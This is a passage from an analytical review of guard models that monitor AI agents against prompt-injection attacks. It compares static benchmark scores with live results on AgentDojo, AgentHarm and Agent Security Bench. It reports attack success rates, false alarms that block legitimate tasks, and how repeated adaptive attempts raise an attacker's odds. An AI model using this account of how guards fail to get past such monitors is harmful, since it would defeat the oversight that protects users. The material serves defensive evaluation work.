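| StepGuard | 93.0 | 1.2% | 75.2 | 79% / 31% | 3.4 / 52.8% |
| TS-Guard | 83.5 | 6.2% | 76.4 | 76% / 24% | 5.4 / 58.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.6 | 12.3% | 65.9 | 53% / 9% | 14.0 / 67.3% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 61.2 | 18.1% | 69.8 | almost 100% / 88% | 1.3 / 18.7% |

On AgentDojo, the guards with higher F1 scores always let fewer attacks through. With four guards, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24.

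F1 is a poor predictor of how guards perform on AgentHarm. It ranks ShieldAgent-THU third, although that guard stopped more harm and more legitimate work than any other. The separate rates for unsafe and safe steps are much better predictors. Guards that caught more of the unsafe steps in the recordings always had lower malicious scores, and the agent always completed fewer benign tasks with guards that flagged more of the safe steps.

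These recordings come from agents in the same environments as the live tests, which makes the live results easier to predict. ATBench does not predict the AgentDojo results nearly as well. ShieldAgent-THU ranks second of the four by accuracy on ATBench and TS-Guard ranks last, but they swap places on live AgentDojo.

Guards with similar static scores can also perform very differently when they run with an agent. Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard with and without their balancing method, which gives more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the guard currently judges less accurately. Average F1 was 82.1 with the method and 81.9 without it, but the agent completed 90.7% of AgentDojo's benign tasks with the first guard and 85.3% with the second. The difference on AgentDyn was 6.7 points. One reason may be that false alarms add up over a task. If errors are independent and a task takes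 4.2 tool calls, a guard that wrongly flags 2% of calls would interrupt about 8% of tasks, and one that wrongly flags 5% would interrupt about 19%.

#### The same guard in different systems

A guard's usefulness depends on how the system responds to its alarms as well as on its verdicts. Mou and colleagues used the guard TS-Guard in two systems. LlamaFirewall, an open-source security framework, ends the task when it detects an attack. Their own system, TS-Flow, returns the guard's explanation to the agent, which can then try something else. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded about 1% of the time in both systems. But the agent completed 42.8% of users' tasks with TS-Flow and 20.8% with LlamaFirewall, compared with 26.9% without any defence. Scoring the guard on recorded steps could not have predicted this difference, because both systems used the same guard.

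The explanation itself also helps. On Agent Security Bench's indirect injections, 7.0% of attacks succeeded when the agent received TS-Guard's full output, compared with 26.0% when it received only the safety rating.

The results for ShieldAgent-THU depend even more on the system. When Zheng and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, the rate of successful attacks fell only from 25.1% to 18.1%. When Mou and colleagues used it with an agent based on Qwen2.5-14B, the rate fell from 17.6% to 0.9%, lower than with any other defence they tried, but the share of users' tasks completed also fell, from 42.6% to 26.4%. The two studies used different agents and may have handled blocked calls differently. Neither paper explains the contradiction, but a guard's live results evidently depend on the rest of the system too.

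All of these tests also use simulated environments and fixed attacks. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who adapt to the guard. A success rate of 1.2% is reassuring for a single attempt, but an attacker who can send 50 varied messages, each with an independent 1.2% chance of success, has about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.988⁵⁰).

A convincing test would need more guards and an operator willing to randomise. The operator would assign each incoming task at random to one of, say, ten guards, keeping the agent and the treatment of blocked calls the same. Real attacks may be too rare to measure, so a separate team would plant harmless ones and revise them whenever a guard blocked them. The operator would then rank the guards by successful attacks, completed tasks and false alarms, and compare each ranking with the guards' ranking on each benchmark.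 With ten guards, the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance. Because ShieldAgent-THU performed so differently in two systems, the operator should repeat the trial with a second agent before relying on the ranking.
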